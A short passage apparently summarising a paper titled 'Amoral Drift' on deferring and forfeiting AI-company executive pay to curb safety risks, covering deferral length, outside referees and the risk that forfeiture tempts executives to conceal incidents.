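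After the 2008 financial crisis, international guidelines called for banks to defer 40% to 60% of senior executives' variable pay for at least three years. *Amoral Drift* argues that three years would probably be too short for AI, because some dangers may appear much later. Longer delays would make recruiting harder, because other developers would pay sooner. Safety is also hard to measure, and a board that had drifted from its mission could set easy targets. The paper suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

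Forfeiture could also encourage concealment, because an executive who would lose $50 million over a reported incident has a strong reason to misclassify it. A company could reduce that temptation by making executives forfeit more pay for hiding a failure than for reporting one. Even then, the penalty would work better on hired executives than on founders. The founder with 2% of the $1 trillion developer would still lose $4 million from the six-week delay, sixteen times what halving the danger would save on $50 million of deferred pay.
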